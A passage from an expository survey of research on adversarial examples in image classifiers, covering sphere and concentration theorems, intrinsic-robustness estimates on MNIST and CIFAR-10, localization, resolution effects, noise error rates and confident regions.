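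An earlier paper, *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018), found this failure in a trained network. The network classified spheres of radius 1 and 10 in 100 dimensions with 100% accuracy, but Jacobsen's team could still move inner points to the outer sphere without changing the prediction. They attribute this to the network's insensitivity to relevant information, not to a shortage of training data. The spheres are 9 apart, so these changes are large, and the result doesn't directly apply to small perturbation budgets.

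### Finding errors without the weights

The attacks by Gilmer and colleagues used the network's gradient. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) asked how many labels an attacker without access to the weights would have to request. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the training algorithm, but not the training set. It succeeds if it fools the model on at least half as many inputs as the best possible attack would.

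They proved that for a simplified model whose errors form a single cap in a random position, the number of queries an attacker needs must grow in proportion to the dimension n. They conjecture that the quadratic network is at least as hard to attack, because its error set is more complicated. Describing an ellipsoid takes about n² numbers, so they expect roughly n² queries to be enough, or about 250,000 in 500 dimensions. If so, hiding the weights would slow an attacker down, but the attacker could still find the errors.

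### Perfect and robust classifiers

The spheres task does not force a model to have errors. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the quadratic network on an unlimited supply of fresh points instead of a fixed set, all 500 coefficients ended up in the correct range. The network then had no adversarial inputs on the spheres. (More training does not always help, since a network that started with correct coefficients developed errors as training continued.)

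A perfect classifier can also resist attacks that leave the spheres. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, point out that the simple rule with a threshold of 1.15 withstands every change shorter than 0.15. No classifier can do better, because the spheres are 0.3 apart and a point midway between them is equally close to both.

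Writing down this rule requires knowing how the data arose. Learning a robust classifier from examples is harder. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, did this using the distances between points. In high dimensions, two random inner points are about 1.41 apart, an inner and an outer point about 1.64, and two outer points about 1.84. If we link every pair of points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41, the inner points form one densely linked group and the outer points remain isolated. A new point belongs to the inner sphere if it links to the group.

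Garg and colleagues turn the links into numerical features by taking eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph, then train an ordinary classifier on those features. They prove that a budget of one-eighth of the gap, or 0.0375, leaves the features of nearly all points unchanged. The share of exceptions shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. The result is for large n, and 500 is not quite large enough to bring all inner pairs within the threshold, since about 0.7% are still farther apart.

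A nearest-neighbour classifier, which is a simpler method, fails because of the same distances. It gives each point the label of the closest training example, and for an outer point that example is usually on the inner sphere. Głuch and Urbanke (2020) note that this method might need a number of examples that grows faster than exponentially with n. They also cite a general algorithm that could learn a robust ellipsoid from about n⁴ examples. For n = 500 that is about 60 billion, ignoring constant factors, while the quadratic network needed 50 million to become perfect on the spheres.

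The 2019 construction by Głuch and Urbanke starts from any accurate classifier and makes it more robust. It divides the space at random into cells narrower than the gap between the spheres, so no cell contains points of both classes. Every point in a cell then gets the label that the original classifier most often gives to data in that cell. This at most doubles the error rate, and an attacker can change the label only by pushing a point into another cell. But the guaranteed perturbation budget shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and it can fall well short of the best possible when the original classifier is extremely accurate.

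These classifiers are consistent with the bound because their error rates are zero or very small. Głuch and Urbanke (2020) calculate that withstanding changes comparable to the gap requires an error rate that falls exponentially with n. They also claim that withstanding changes proportional to 1/√n requires an error rate that falls exponentially with √n. This requirement is too strict, because a cap covering 1% of the sphere lies about 2.33/√n from the average point however large n is.

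Gilmer and colleagues conclude that their theorem reduces the question of why models are vulnerable to why they still make a few errors. They say it is unclear whether anything similar holds for images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, also treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry, not as a proof that robustness on real images is impossible.

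## Whether real images meet the theorems' assumptions

A sphere is the same in every direction, so an error set of a given size cannot be far from most points on the sphere. Images vary much more in some directions than in others, which can allow an error set of the same size to lie farther from most images. Researchers have estimated how much farther it could lie in several image collections.

### A half-space of MNIST digits

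In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), an earlier version of their paper on spheres, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues looked for a set that contains 1% of MNIST digits and lies as far as possible from the rest. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In MNIST, the first 100 of the 784 directions account for most of the variation. They placed a plane perpendicular to the top direction so that 1% of the training images lay beyond it. The half-space beyond the plane also contained 1% of the test images, and its average distance from a test image was 6.59.

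An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, which is a change of 0.046 per pixel if spread evenly. The half-space has an error rate of 1%, and its errors are at an average distance of 6.59, or 0.235 per pixel. No theorem can therefore show that every classifier with a 1% error rate must have errors closer than that on average. The network's errors were about five times closer than its error rate required.

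A network that Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images had an error rate of 1.4% and an average distance of 5.0 to the nearest error found. It made twice as many errors as the ordinary network, but they were almost four times as far away. Both distances come from attacks that may miss the nearest error, so the true distances could be smaller.

The distance to the errors depends heavily on their direction. A half-space along a direction in which MNIST hardly varies contained only 0.01% of the digits, but lay an average of 0.084 from a digit. If the digits' positions along each direction were normally distributed, these figures would imply a standard deviation of 2.8 along the first direction and 0.023 along this one. This fits the boundary-tilting account, in which a classifier becomes fragile by relying on directions in which the data barely vary.

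No trained model has the first half-space as its error set. The half-space shows what the data allow, but it doesn't show whether training can achieve it.

### Estimating concentration from samples

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) turned this kind of search into a general method. Suppose a classifier misclassifies at least a share α of the data. Let h be the smallest share of the data that a set containing at least α of it can cover once the set is expanded to include every point within ε. Then at most 1 − h of inputs can be farther than ε from an error, for any such classifier. This limit is the data's intrinsic robustness.

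The method works from a sample of images, so it has to restrict the sets it considers. Otherwise, one could draw tiny balls around 1% of the images, and these would lie far from the rest of the sample, but almost no new image would fall inside them. Mahloujifar and colleagues used unions of balls for ℓ2 budgets and the space outside a union of boxes for ℓ∞ budgets. They proved that the best such set gives the true value in the limit, if the number of shapes and the sample size grow together in the right way. However, their search may not find the best set.

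Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the balls and boxes with half-spaces. The expansion of a half-space is another half-space, and a simple formula gives its distance from any image. For normally distributed data and ℓ2 budgets, where half-spaces expand least, the expansion of the best one covers a share

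Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ),

where Φ is the normal percentile curve and σ is the data's standard deviation in the direction of greatest variation.

The number of dimensions does not appear in this formula, and σ can be large when pixels vary together. Suppose the average brightness of images has a standard deviation of 0.1. With 3,072 coordinates, the standard deviation along the direction that brightens every pixel equally is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. A change of ℓ2 length 1.74 is then 0.31 standard deviations, and it expands the brightest 5% of images to about 9% of all images. For uniform random static, the standard deviation in every direction is 0.29, so the same change is six standard deviations and expands the brightest 5% to almost all images. Higher resolution would not alter the 9%, because the allowed change per coordinate and the spread of brightness stay the same.

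Prescott and colleagues' algorithm takes each principal component of the data as a candidate direction, along with versions that raise its entries to various powers. For each candidate, it positions a plane so that a share α of the images lies beyond it. It then keeps the half-space with the smallest expansion and computes the final estimate on a separate set of images. On normally distributed data with 784 dimensions, the algorithm estimated that a set containing half the data expands to cover 84.18%, and the exact answer is 84.13%. Every set the 2019 method found expanded to cover everything.

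The table gives both methods' limits on robust accuracy, assuming an error rate of 1% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the highest robust accuracy that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured among the networks they trained for *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*.

| Data | ℓ∞ budget | Limit, balls and boxes (2019) | Limit, half-spaces (2021) | Trained network (2020) |
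|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 96.4% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 92.8% | 98.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 81.9% | 93.7% | 52.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 71.2% | 92.7% | – |

Apart from sampling error, a better set could only raise these limits, so the data may permit higher robust accuracy than they indicate. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, concentration lowers the highest possible robust accuracy only from 95% to 93.7%. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important reason why existing classifiers are fragile on these data sets.

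The CIFAR-10 comparison is not quite fair, because the trained network got 15% of clean images wrong. If the images' spread along the chosen direction is roughly normal, moving the plane to cut off 15% of them would give an expansion of about 17%. The limit would then be about 83%, still leaving a gap of about 30 points. Yang and colleagues were comparing training methods, not aiming for the best score, so a better-trained network could narrow the gap. But their attack took only ten steps, and a stronger one could widen it. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, there is no gap.

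These estimates are for images of 28 × 28 and 32 × 32 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that such studies do not measure how concentration changes when the same images are given at a higher resolution.

#### Errors that a classifier would make

The half-space that expands least may be an unrealistic error set. For instance, it might contain the brightest images, and a classifier has no particular reason to get all of those wrong. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) makes this objection to the standard estimates, which ignore labels. Leading classifiers tend to err on images with high label uncertainty, which roughly means that the correct label is ambiguous.

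The paper therefore searches only among sets with high label uncertainty. This can only raise the smallest expansion, so the limit on robustness is the same or lower. The new limit is also more relevant to real classifiers, although a future classifier might make different kinds of errors. The paper suggests a classifier could become more accurate and robust by declining to label ambiguous inputs.

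### Distances between classes

These limits do not apply to a perfect classifier, but it can still be fragile if the classes are close together. In four data sets, Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. The data sets included SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses some of ImageNet's classes.

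| Data | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Every distance in the table is more than twice the budget, so an attacker cannot move images from two different classes to the same point.

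Yang and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists whenever classes are separated in this way. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For an input x, let fᵢ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest possible member of class i, divided by r. The classifier chooses the class with the smallest value. An input from class y has a value of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other class. The function f is smooth, in the sense that each value changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance. A change of size r therefore alters each value by at most 1, so no other class can have a smaller value than y.

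If the distance of 0.212 held for all possible CIFAR-10 images, this classifier would withstand any change smaller than 0.106 per coordinate, more than three times the usual budget. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict. They also cite work that uses optimal transport to estimate how many errors an attacker can force on any classifier. The estimate is zero for standard data sets and typical budgets.

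But the theorem covers every image a class could contain, while the table covers only samples. In many dimensions, samples can be far apart even when the classes touch. For example, images of random static with 3,072 coordinates can be divided into two classes by whether they are brighter or darker than mid-grey on average. Two such images almost always differ by more than 0.9 in at least one coordinate. In a set of 50,000 images, the chance of finding even one pair that doesn't is about 1 in 20,000. Yang and colleagues' method would therefore put the classes more than 0.9 apart, even though changing each coordinate by 8/255 can move practically every image into the other class.

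Yang and colleagues acknowledge the difference between samples and classes, but they argue that close pairs must be rare because none appear in the test sets. They therefore still expect high robust accuracy to be possible on that data. The static example is a counterexample to that inference, because every image in it is close to the other class even though no close pair appears in the sample. The large distances that Yang and colleagues found are only weak evidence that a robust classifier exists, although small distances would have been strong evidence against one.

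The networks learned to resist attacks on their training images. One CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images but only 43.5% on test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% for the best method, but did not help two other methods on CIFAR-10. For these networks, at least, much of the difficulty was in extending robustness to new images.

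### Localization and separation

The concentration theorems assume classes that spread widely through the space. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) ask what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists. They scale the inputs to fit inside a ball of radius 1, far enough from its edge that an ℓ2 perturbation of size at most ε cannot move them outside it.

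Their necessary condition is that at least one class is localized, meaning nearly all its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions n.

1. Let A be the region that the classifier labels as class k, and let S be the safe part of A, where no change of length ε leads out of A.
2. The ε-expansion of S fits inside A. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result about the volumes of sums of sets, vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ vol(S)^(1/n) + ε · vol(B)^(1/n), where B is the unit ball.
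3. Since A fits inside B, this gives vol(S) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ · vol(A), which is at most e^(−nε) · vol(A).
4. If the classifier's error rate under attack is at most δ, some class must have at least 1 − δ of its inputs in S.

For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.05, the safe region fills less than 10⁻⁶⁶ of the region with that label. This requirement is easy to meet in so many dimensions. For example, a class that spreads evenly over a ball of radius 0.95 occupies an even smaller fraction of the unit ball. If the classes are equally common and δ is small, every class has to be localized.

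Localization alone does not guarantee robustness, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues' sufficient condition therefore also requires the classes to be separated. Each class k must have at least 1 − δ of its probability in some set Sₖ, and at most a fraction γ of its probability may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier can then assign label k to every input within ε of Sₖ, except those also within ε of another class's set. This leaves at most δ + γ of inputs vulnerable. The required separation is 2ε because two neighbouring classes each need a margin of ε.

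Pal and colleagues show how such data avoid the sphere theorem with an example that puts one class in a small cap around a point P and spreads the other evenly over the rest of the sphere. In the first class, the distance from P is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.1. This makes the density at P infinite, so the sphere theorem guarantees nothing. If a classifier's boundary is at the rim of the cap, perturbations of up to 0.01 can change its output on only a tenth of the first class and almost none of the second.

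The classifier's robustness depends on how the first class is distributed within the cap. If the class were spread evenly over the same cap in 500 dimensions, it would still be confined to a tiny part of the sphere, but more than 99% of it would lie within 0.001 of the rim, so the same classifier would be fragile.

Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists under the sufficient condition, but give no general way to find it. They construct one for the special case where classes lie near different low-dimensional flat subspaces. This classifier rebuilds an input from a few training examples and predicts from their labels. On MNIST, it withstood some large changes, roughly parallel to the subspaces, that defeated a standard defence. They note that real data may not have this structure.

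### Measuring localization

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localization directly, using the same pictures at several resolutions. For each class, they drew the smallest box that contains all its images, with sides parallel to the class's principal components. They then computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n,

so that a box with the same volume and equal sides would have sides of length e^(−λ). The unit cube itself has λ = 0. For VegSeed, a collection of photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. Averages for a collection of food photographs rose from 0.82 to 2.27, and for a collection of AI-generated images from 1.28 to 2.70. Since λ is itself a rate per dimension, a rising λ means that the classes' share of the cube shrinks faster than exponentially.

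Even the lowest of these averages makes the cube theorem useless. A class inside a box of volume e^(−λn) must have a peak density of at least e^(λn), which for λ = 0.80 and n = 3,072 is about 10¹⁰⁶⁷. If γ is now the attacker's mean squared change per coordinate, the theorem's limit on the share of safe inputs is at least

e^(n(λ − πγ)) / (2π√(nγ)).

This falls below 1 only when πγ is about as large as λ, which requires γ ≈ 0.25. At that value, the attacker would have to change a typical coordinate by half the range from black to white. In Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' experiments, γ was typically between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴.

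At budgets that small, though, nearly any class is too localized for the theorem. With γ = 10⁻⁴, the guarantee already disappears for a class that fills a box with sides of 0.999. A high λ invalidates a guarantee that compares the class with the whole cube, but the same argument works inside a smaller box. For example, λ = 0.80 corresponds to a box with sides of 0.45, and nothing about such a box makes robustness possible. If two classes split this box down the middle, the cube theorem gives a stronger guarantee inside it than in the full cube, because a fixed budget is larger relative to the box. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, for at least one of the two classes, at most one input in 10²¹ would be safe.

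The boxes around real classes have a few long sides and many short ones. Their small volume is largely unrelated to class, since the boxes around whole collections are also small. At 96 × 96, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured a λ of 2.31 for the whole VegSeed collection, compared with a class average of 2.91, and 2.46 for the whole collection of AI-generated images, compared with 2.70. Each class therefore occupies a small part of its collection's box, but these volumes don't show whether there are gaps between the classes. The researchers say that assessing separation is generally intractable for real images, and their attacks became easier at higher resolutions even as λ rose.

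The samples are another weakness. A box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions, and VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class, so the researchers made 100 altered versions of each photograph by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. They describe this as a numerical device and do not claim that the results represent the true distribution of images.

At 96 × 96 pixels, there are 30,000 versions, only slightly more than the 27,648 dimensions. With so few samples, principal component analysis underestimates the spread in the directions where the data vary least, which makes λ too high. For normally distributed data, the excess is about 0.03 at 32 × 32 and 0.39 at 96 × 96, according to a standard formula. Sample size alone would then account for about a sixth of the rise in VegSeed. The excess could be larger for altered copies of the same photographs,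 which are less varied than independent images. A box can also be much bigger than the region its contents fill, which lowers λ. The evidence for strong localization is good, but the exact rate of increase is uncertain.

### Human vision as an existence proof

People recognize photographs accurately, and changes too small to notice do not affect their answers. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) treats this as proof that robust classifiers exist for many image tasks. Pal and colleagues showed that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are localized, and they argue from the same observation that natural images probably are.

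If the writer's intention determines a digit's true label, people make errors too, such as reading a badly written 5 as a 6. If digits were strongly concentrated, most of them would be close to such an error. Yet Pal and colleagues observe that people seem very robust to small ℓ2 changes, which also suggests that digits are not concentrated enough for the theorems about existing errors to apply.

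However, Pal and colleagues also call human robustness imperfect. In experiments where people see an image only briefly, changes designed to fool neural networks can influence their answers too. People do better with more time, so the best evidence for human robustness comes from people who can glance at an image several times, whereas a network usually has to label it in a single pass.

Human vision has also faced weaker tests than networks have. An attacker can compute a network's gradient exactly, but nobody can do this for a person's visual system. Everyday experience rules out frequent errors under random invisible changes, and the experiments that show people networks' adversarial images test only a few particular directions. Szegedy and colleagues' digit classifiers would also have passed a test with random noise, even though adversarial changes fooled them. A small change that nobody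 has found might still mislead a person who looks carefully, although there is no evidence of one.

Certified defences provide evidence that does not depend on people. They come with a proof that no change within a given budget can alter the model's answer on a particular input, so they cover even changes that no search has found. Pal and colleagues cite defences with useful guarantees on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the guaranteed budgets can be small. In their own MNIST test, one widely used method could not guarantee better accuracy than guessing once the budget exceeded about 6% of an image's length.

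Even if people classify images robustly, a learning algorithm may be unable to find a robust classifier from labelled images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* proves this for a constructed family of problems. In each problem, the sign of one coordinate always gives the correct label, but a small change to the input can flip that sign. The label is also a function of other coordinates whose signs a small change cannot flip, so a classifier that computes this function is perfectly robust. A learning algorithm can reach 100% ordinary accuracy by using the fragile coordinate, but the robust function differs from problem to problem, and the training examples contain too little information to determine it. Averaged over the family, every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51%.

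## Resolution, noise and confident regions in trained image models

One way to test whether higher dimension makes networks fragile is to change the number of pixels while keeping the pictures the same. If it does, the same pictures should be easier to attack at higher resolution.

### Enlarged digits

Shafahi and colleagues ran this test on MNIST by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. Networks with ordinary training became far easier to fool as the digits grew. But they also proved that the best possible classifier becomes no easier to fool, because the ℓ2 change it can withstand grows in proportion to b.

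The best possible robustness per pixel is the same at every image size, because we can turn a classifier of small digits into a classifier of enlarged ones, and the reverse. Suppose a classifier of small digits withstands every change shorter than ε. To classify an enlarged digit, we average each b × b block of pixels and give the result to that classifier. A change of length δ to the enlarged digit moves the averages by at most δ/b, so the new classifier withstands every change shorter than bε. In the other direction, we enlarge a small digit and give it to a classifier of enlarged digits. Enlarging multiplies the length of any change by b, so if that classifier withstands every change shorter than bε, the new one withstands every change shorter than ε.

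Networks that Shafahi's group trained on attacked images (adversarial training) behaved as the theorem predicts. The curve of attack success against ℓ2 budget doubled in width each time the resolution of the digits doubled, from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 and then to 112 × 112. The extra fragility of the ordinary networks therefore came from their training, since extra pixels do not lower the theorem's limit.

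Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10 photographs. The two tasks have almost the same number of coordinates (3,136 and 3,072) and ten classes each, yet the CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They concluded that the data distribution matters more than the dimension. The comparison supports that conclusion but doesn't show which property of the data is responsible. They suggested that photographs are more spread out than digits, so the concentration theorems come closer to applying to them. In the later half-space estimates, however, concentration lowers the limit on CIFAR-10 by only about a point. CIFAR-10 is also harder to classify without any attack, and its classes lie closer together.

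### Shrunken photographs

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the enlarged digits too simple to settle the matter. Copying a pixel adds coordinates but no information, whereas a large photograph contains detail that a small version lacks. They therefore started with large pictures and shrank them to 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400 pixels.

They used the same three collections as in their localization measurements: VegSeed, the food photographs (Food-30) and the AI-generated images (ResynthDB). The task on ResynthDB is to identify which of ten image generators made each picture. For every collection and resolution, they trained four network designs in four versions: undefended, adversarially trained, with JPEG-compressed input, and with denoised input. This gave 192 networks. They ran a gradient attack on each network, stopping as soon as the label changed, and recorded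 the mean squared error (the average squared change per coordinate) at which the attack succeeded on 90% of the images the network had classified correctly.

The table gives this figure for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions. Each ℓ2 length is the square root of the product of the mean squared error and the number of coordinates. The number of coordinates rises 39-fold between the two resolutions, from 12,288 to 480,000.

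| Collection | Mean squared error, 64 × 64 | Mean squared error, 400 × 400 | Reduction | ℓ2 length, 64 × 64 | ℓ2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30 | 3.15 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.66 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.6-fold | 1.97 | 5.21 |
| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 15-fold | 2.86 | 4.55 |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.28 × 10⁻⁶ | 22-fold | 0.93 | 1.25 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial inputs become easier to construct as dimension rises. On Food-30, the change needed to each colour value falls from about 4.5 steps of the 8-bit scale to 1.9, but the total change is 2.65 times as long in ℓ2 norm. The 400 × 400 network would therefore be easier to fool if the attacker were limited to a fixed change per pixel, but harder if the total ℓ2 change were fixed.

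The figures for all three collections fall between two simple predictions. If extra pixels only repeated existing ones, as in the enlarged digits, the mean squared error would stay the same and the ℓ2 distance to the nearest error would grow 6.25-fold. If that distance stayed constant, as in the cube theorem and in random networks, the mean squared error would fall 39-fold. The cube theorem cannot explain the trend, because the researchers' measurements show that the classes are too localized for it.

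For some undefended networks, even the total length of the change needed fell as resolution rose. On ResynthDB, the undefended ResNet-50 (a common convolutional network) needed a change of length 0.29 at 64 × 64 and 0.16 at 400 × 400, and the mean squared error of the change fell about 130-fold. The typical change to a pixel value at 400 × 400 is about 6% of one 8-bit step, so saving the attacked picture as an ordinary image file would erase most of the change. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension has a stronger effect when a task depends on weak cues, such as the traces a generator leaves in its pictures. This agrees with the linear account, in which a classifier can be accurate by combining many coordinates that each carry a tiny amount of evidence.

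#### What else changed with resolution

The number of inputs to the network cannot be the whole cause. One of the four designs uses the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. This design first resizes every picture to 224 × 224, so the encoder receives 150,528 numbers whatever the resolution of the collection. The mean squared error for the undefended version still fell 6.5-fold on Food-30 and 26-fold on ResynthDB. Finer detail in the pictures or finer control for the attacker could explain this.

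Adversarial training may also have improved robustness more for small images. During training, the attack took up to 200 steps with a step size of 0.01 at every resolution. If each step had an ℓ2 length of 0.01, as is usual for this kind of attack, the total change to a training image was never longer than 2. That limit allows a much larger change per pixel at 64 × 64 than at 400 × 400. This cannot explain the trend in undefended networks, but it could have contributed to the figures in the table, most of which come from adversarially trained networks. On VegSeed, the most robust design also differed between the two resolutions.

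Forcing a particular wrong label took more change than causing any wrong label. On Food-30, the mean squared error averaged over target labels was 3.6 times the untargeted figure at 64 × 64 and 2.6 times at 400 × 400. This falling ratio agrees with the group's theorem on targeted attacks. In the theorem, however, the ratio falls because reaching a chosen label takes a fixed extra distance, whereas the measured extra distance rose from about 1.7 to 3.2. On ResynthDB, the ratio fell at first and then rose to 3.9 at the highest resolution.

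### Errors in random noise

Random noise is much weaker than an attack of the same length, but enough of it causes errors. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) used the rate of these errors to predict how far an image is from the nearest adversarial input.

Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance d. Gaussian noise adds an independent normal value with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is also normal with standard deviation σ. The network errs when it exceeds d. If this happens in a fraction μ of cases, then

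d = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).

This is the same expression as the bound for concentric spheres, with σ in place of 1/√n.

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the formula puts the boundary 0.23 from the original image. This distance does not depend on the number of dimensions n, but the typical length of the noise does, at about σ√n. In three dimensions the noise is typically 0.17 long, so an error at 0.23 is unsurprising. In 3,072 dimensions it is 5.54 long, so the nearest error is 24 times closer to the original image than the noisy images used to measure the error rate.

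#### Measured and predicted distances

Ford and colleagues illustrated the prediction with two images. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.04 made the network answer "frog" 0.21% of the time, and a gradient attack found an image classified as "frog" at a distance of 0.159. The paper gives the predicted distance as 0.081, but the formula yields 0.115 for that error rate. An error rate of 2.1% would give 0.081, so one of the two published numbers probably has a misplaced decimal point.

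For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The distance to that label predicted from this rate was 0.246, and the attack found an image with that label at 0.189. In both cases the prediction is within a factor of two of the measured distance, although the noise was 14 times as long as the adversarial change for the first image and more than 160 times as long for the panda. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error only 0.024 from the panda. A prediction based on the noise rate for one wrong label can therefore badly overestimate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

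Ford and colleagues repeated the comparison across the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. For each image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used a gradient attack to estimate the distance to the nearest error. For most images, this distance was close to the prediction, both in ordinary networks and in networks trained on noisy images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

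An adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues did not fit the pattern at all. It withstood small attacks much better than an ordinary network, but its accuracy in noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary one. The network seems to have learned to round pixels towards black or white, which cancels small changes and makes its response far from linear. Training can therefore improve robustness to small changes without improving robustness to noise, at least on digits that are already nearly black and white.

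#### What the isoperimetric inequality adds

Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to an image, and a model misclassifies a fraction μ of the resulting noisy images. By the isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) for any model, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Ford and colleagues measured this distance for five networks and found it close to the maximum. These networks therefore could not become much more robust on noisy images without misclassifying fewer of them.

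The theorem does not cover the clean image at the centre of the noise. A model could err on exactly those points that lie more than 5.71 from a certain CIFAR-10 image. With σ = 0.1, about 1% of the noisy versions are that far away, so the error rate is 1%. The noisy versions are typically within about 0.17 of an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest one. Real networks instead have errors about 0.23 from the clean image because their boundaries are nearly flat, and no theorem about noise guarantees that flatness.

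Dimension thus explains why random noise samples reveal so little about nearby errors, but not why the boundary is close. Moving a flat boundary from a distance of 0.23 from the image to 0.5 would require cutting the error rate at σ = 0.1 from 1% to about 3 in 10 million. Training on noisy images falls far short of this. One network trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

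Researchers can also use noise to check defences without a gradient search. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had appeared to work only because they left gradient attacks without a useful gradient, and none improved accuracy in noise.

### Regions of high confidence

Salvatore and colleagues proposed that the boundary might be close because each class's region reaches almost everywhere. They tested this by measuring the dimension of what they call a perceptual manifold, the set of all inputs that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence.

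They sampled this set by starting from an image of uniform random noise and following the gradient that raises the network's confidence in the chosen class, keeping pixel values between 0 and 1, until the confidence passed 90%. They then computed the samples' variance λᵢ along each principal direction and combined the variances into the participation ratio,

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and 3,072 if the variance is equal along every direction of a CIFAR-10 image.

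The ratio was about 3,060 per class for an ordinary wide residual network with a robust accuracy of zero, about 250 for the most robust networks, and about 10 for photographs of a single class. Salvatore and colleagues found the same pattern at higher resolution. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored over 130,000 out of 150,528, while photographs of an ImageNet class scored about 20. CLIP scored over 135,000, and its score was about as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

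Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with lower-dimensional confident regions tended to have higher robust accuracy. The search for these regions started from noise and had to move farther to reach lower-dimensional ones. A few samples from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, while nearly all the others looked like static.

#### Does starting from noise inflate the estimate?

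For ordinary networks, the measured dimension is almost entirely that of the starting noise. Salvatore and colleagues used a million samples, and in the highest-dimensional networks the search barely moved them. A million images of pure noise would give a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite, so the reported 3,060 would be expected if the samples were still essentially noise. A second estimate, from the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500, while a rough calculation for a million pure-noise images gives between 450 and 500.

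The samples do belong to the region, since the network labels them with high confidence. They show that an ordinary network will confidently assign nearly any static to any class after a tiny change. But the ratio of 3,060 depends on where the search starts. If it had started from photographs of other classes, an equally tiny change would have been enough, and the samples would still have been nearly photographs, with a ratio probably closer to 10 than to 3,060. Salvatore and colleagues did start some searches from photographs, but they used them to compare distances, and found that the distances from photographs were slightly shorter than those from noise.

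Strictly, each of these regions has 3,072 dimensions. A network's confidence changes continuously with its input, so any input with more than 90% confidence is surrounded by a small ball of inputs that also exceed 90%. This holds for robust networks too, and presumably for people, who still recognize a cat after a slight change to any pixel. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread across directions.

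The figure of 250 for the most robust networks needs similar care, because a low participation ratio shows that the search added strong common patterns but does not show that the region has lost most of its dimensions. Suppose each sample is the original noise plus a pattern that varies along only ten directions and has a quarter of the noise's total variance. The participation ratio would be about 230, although noise would still account for four-fifths of the variance.

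#### Does the correlation support the causal claim?

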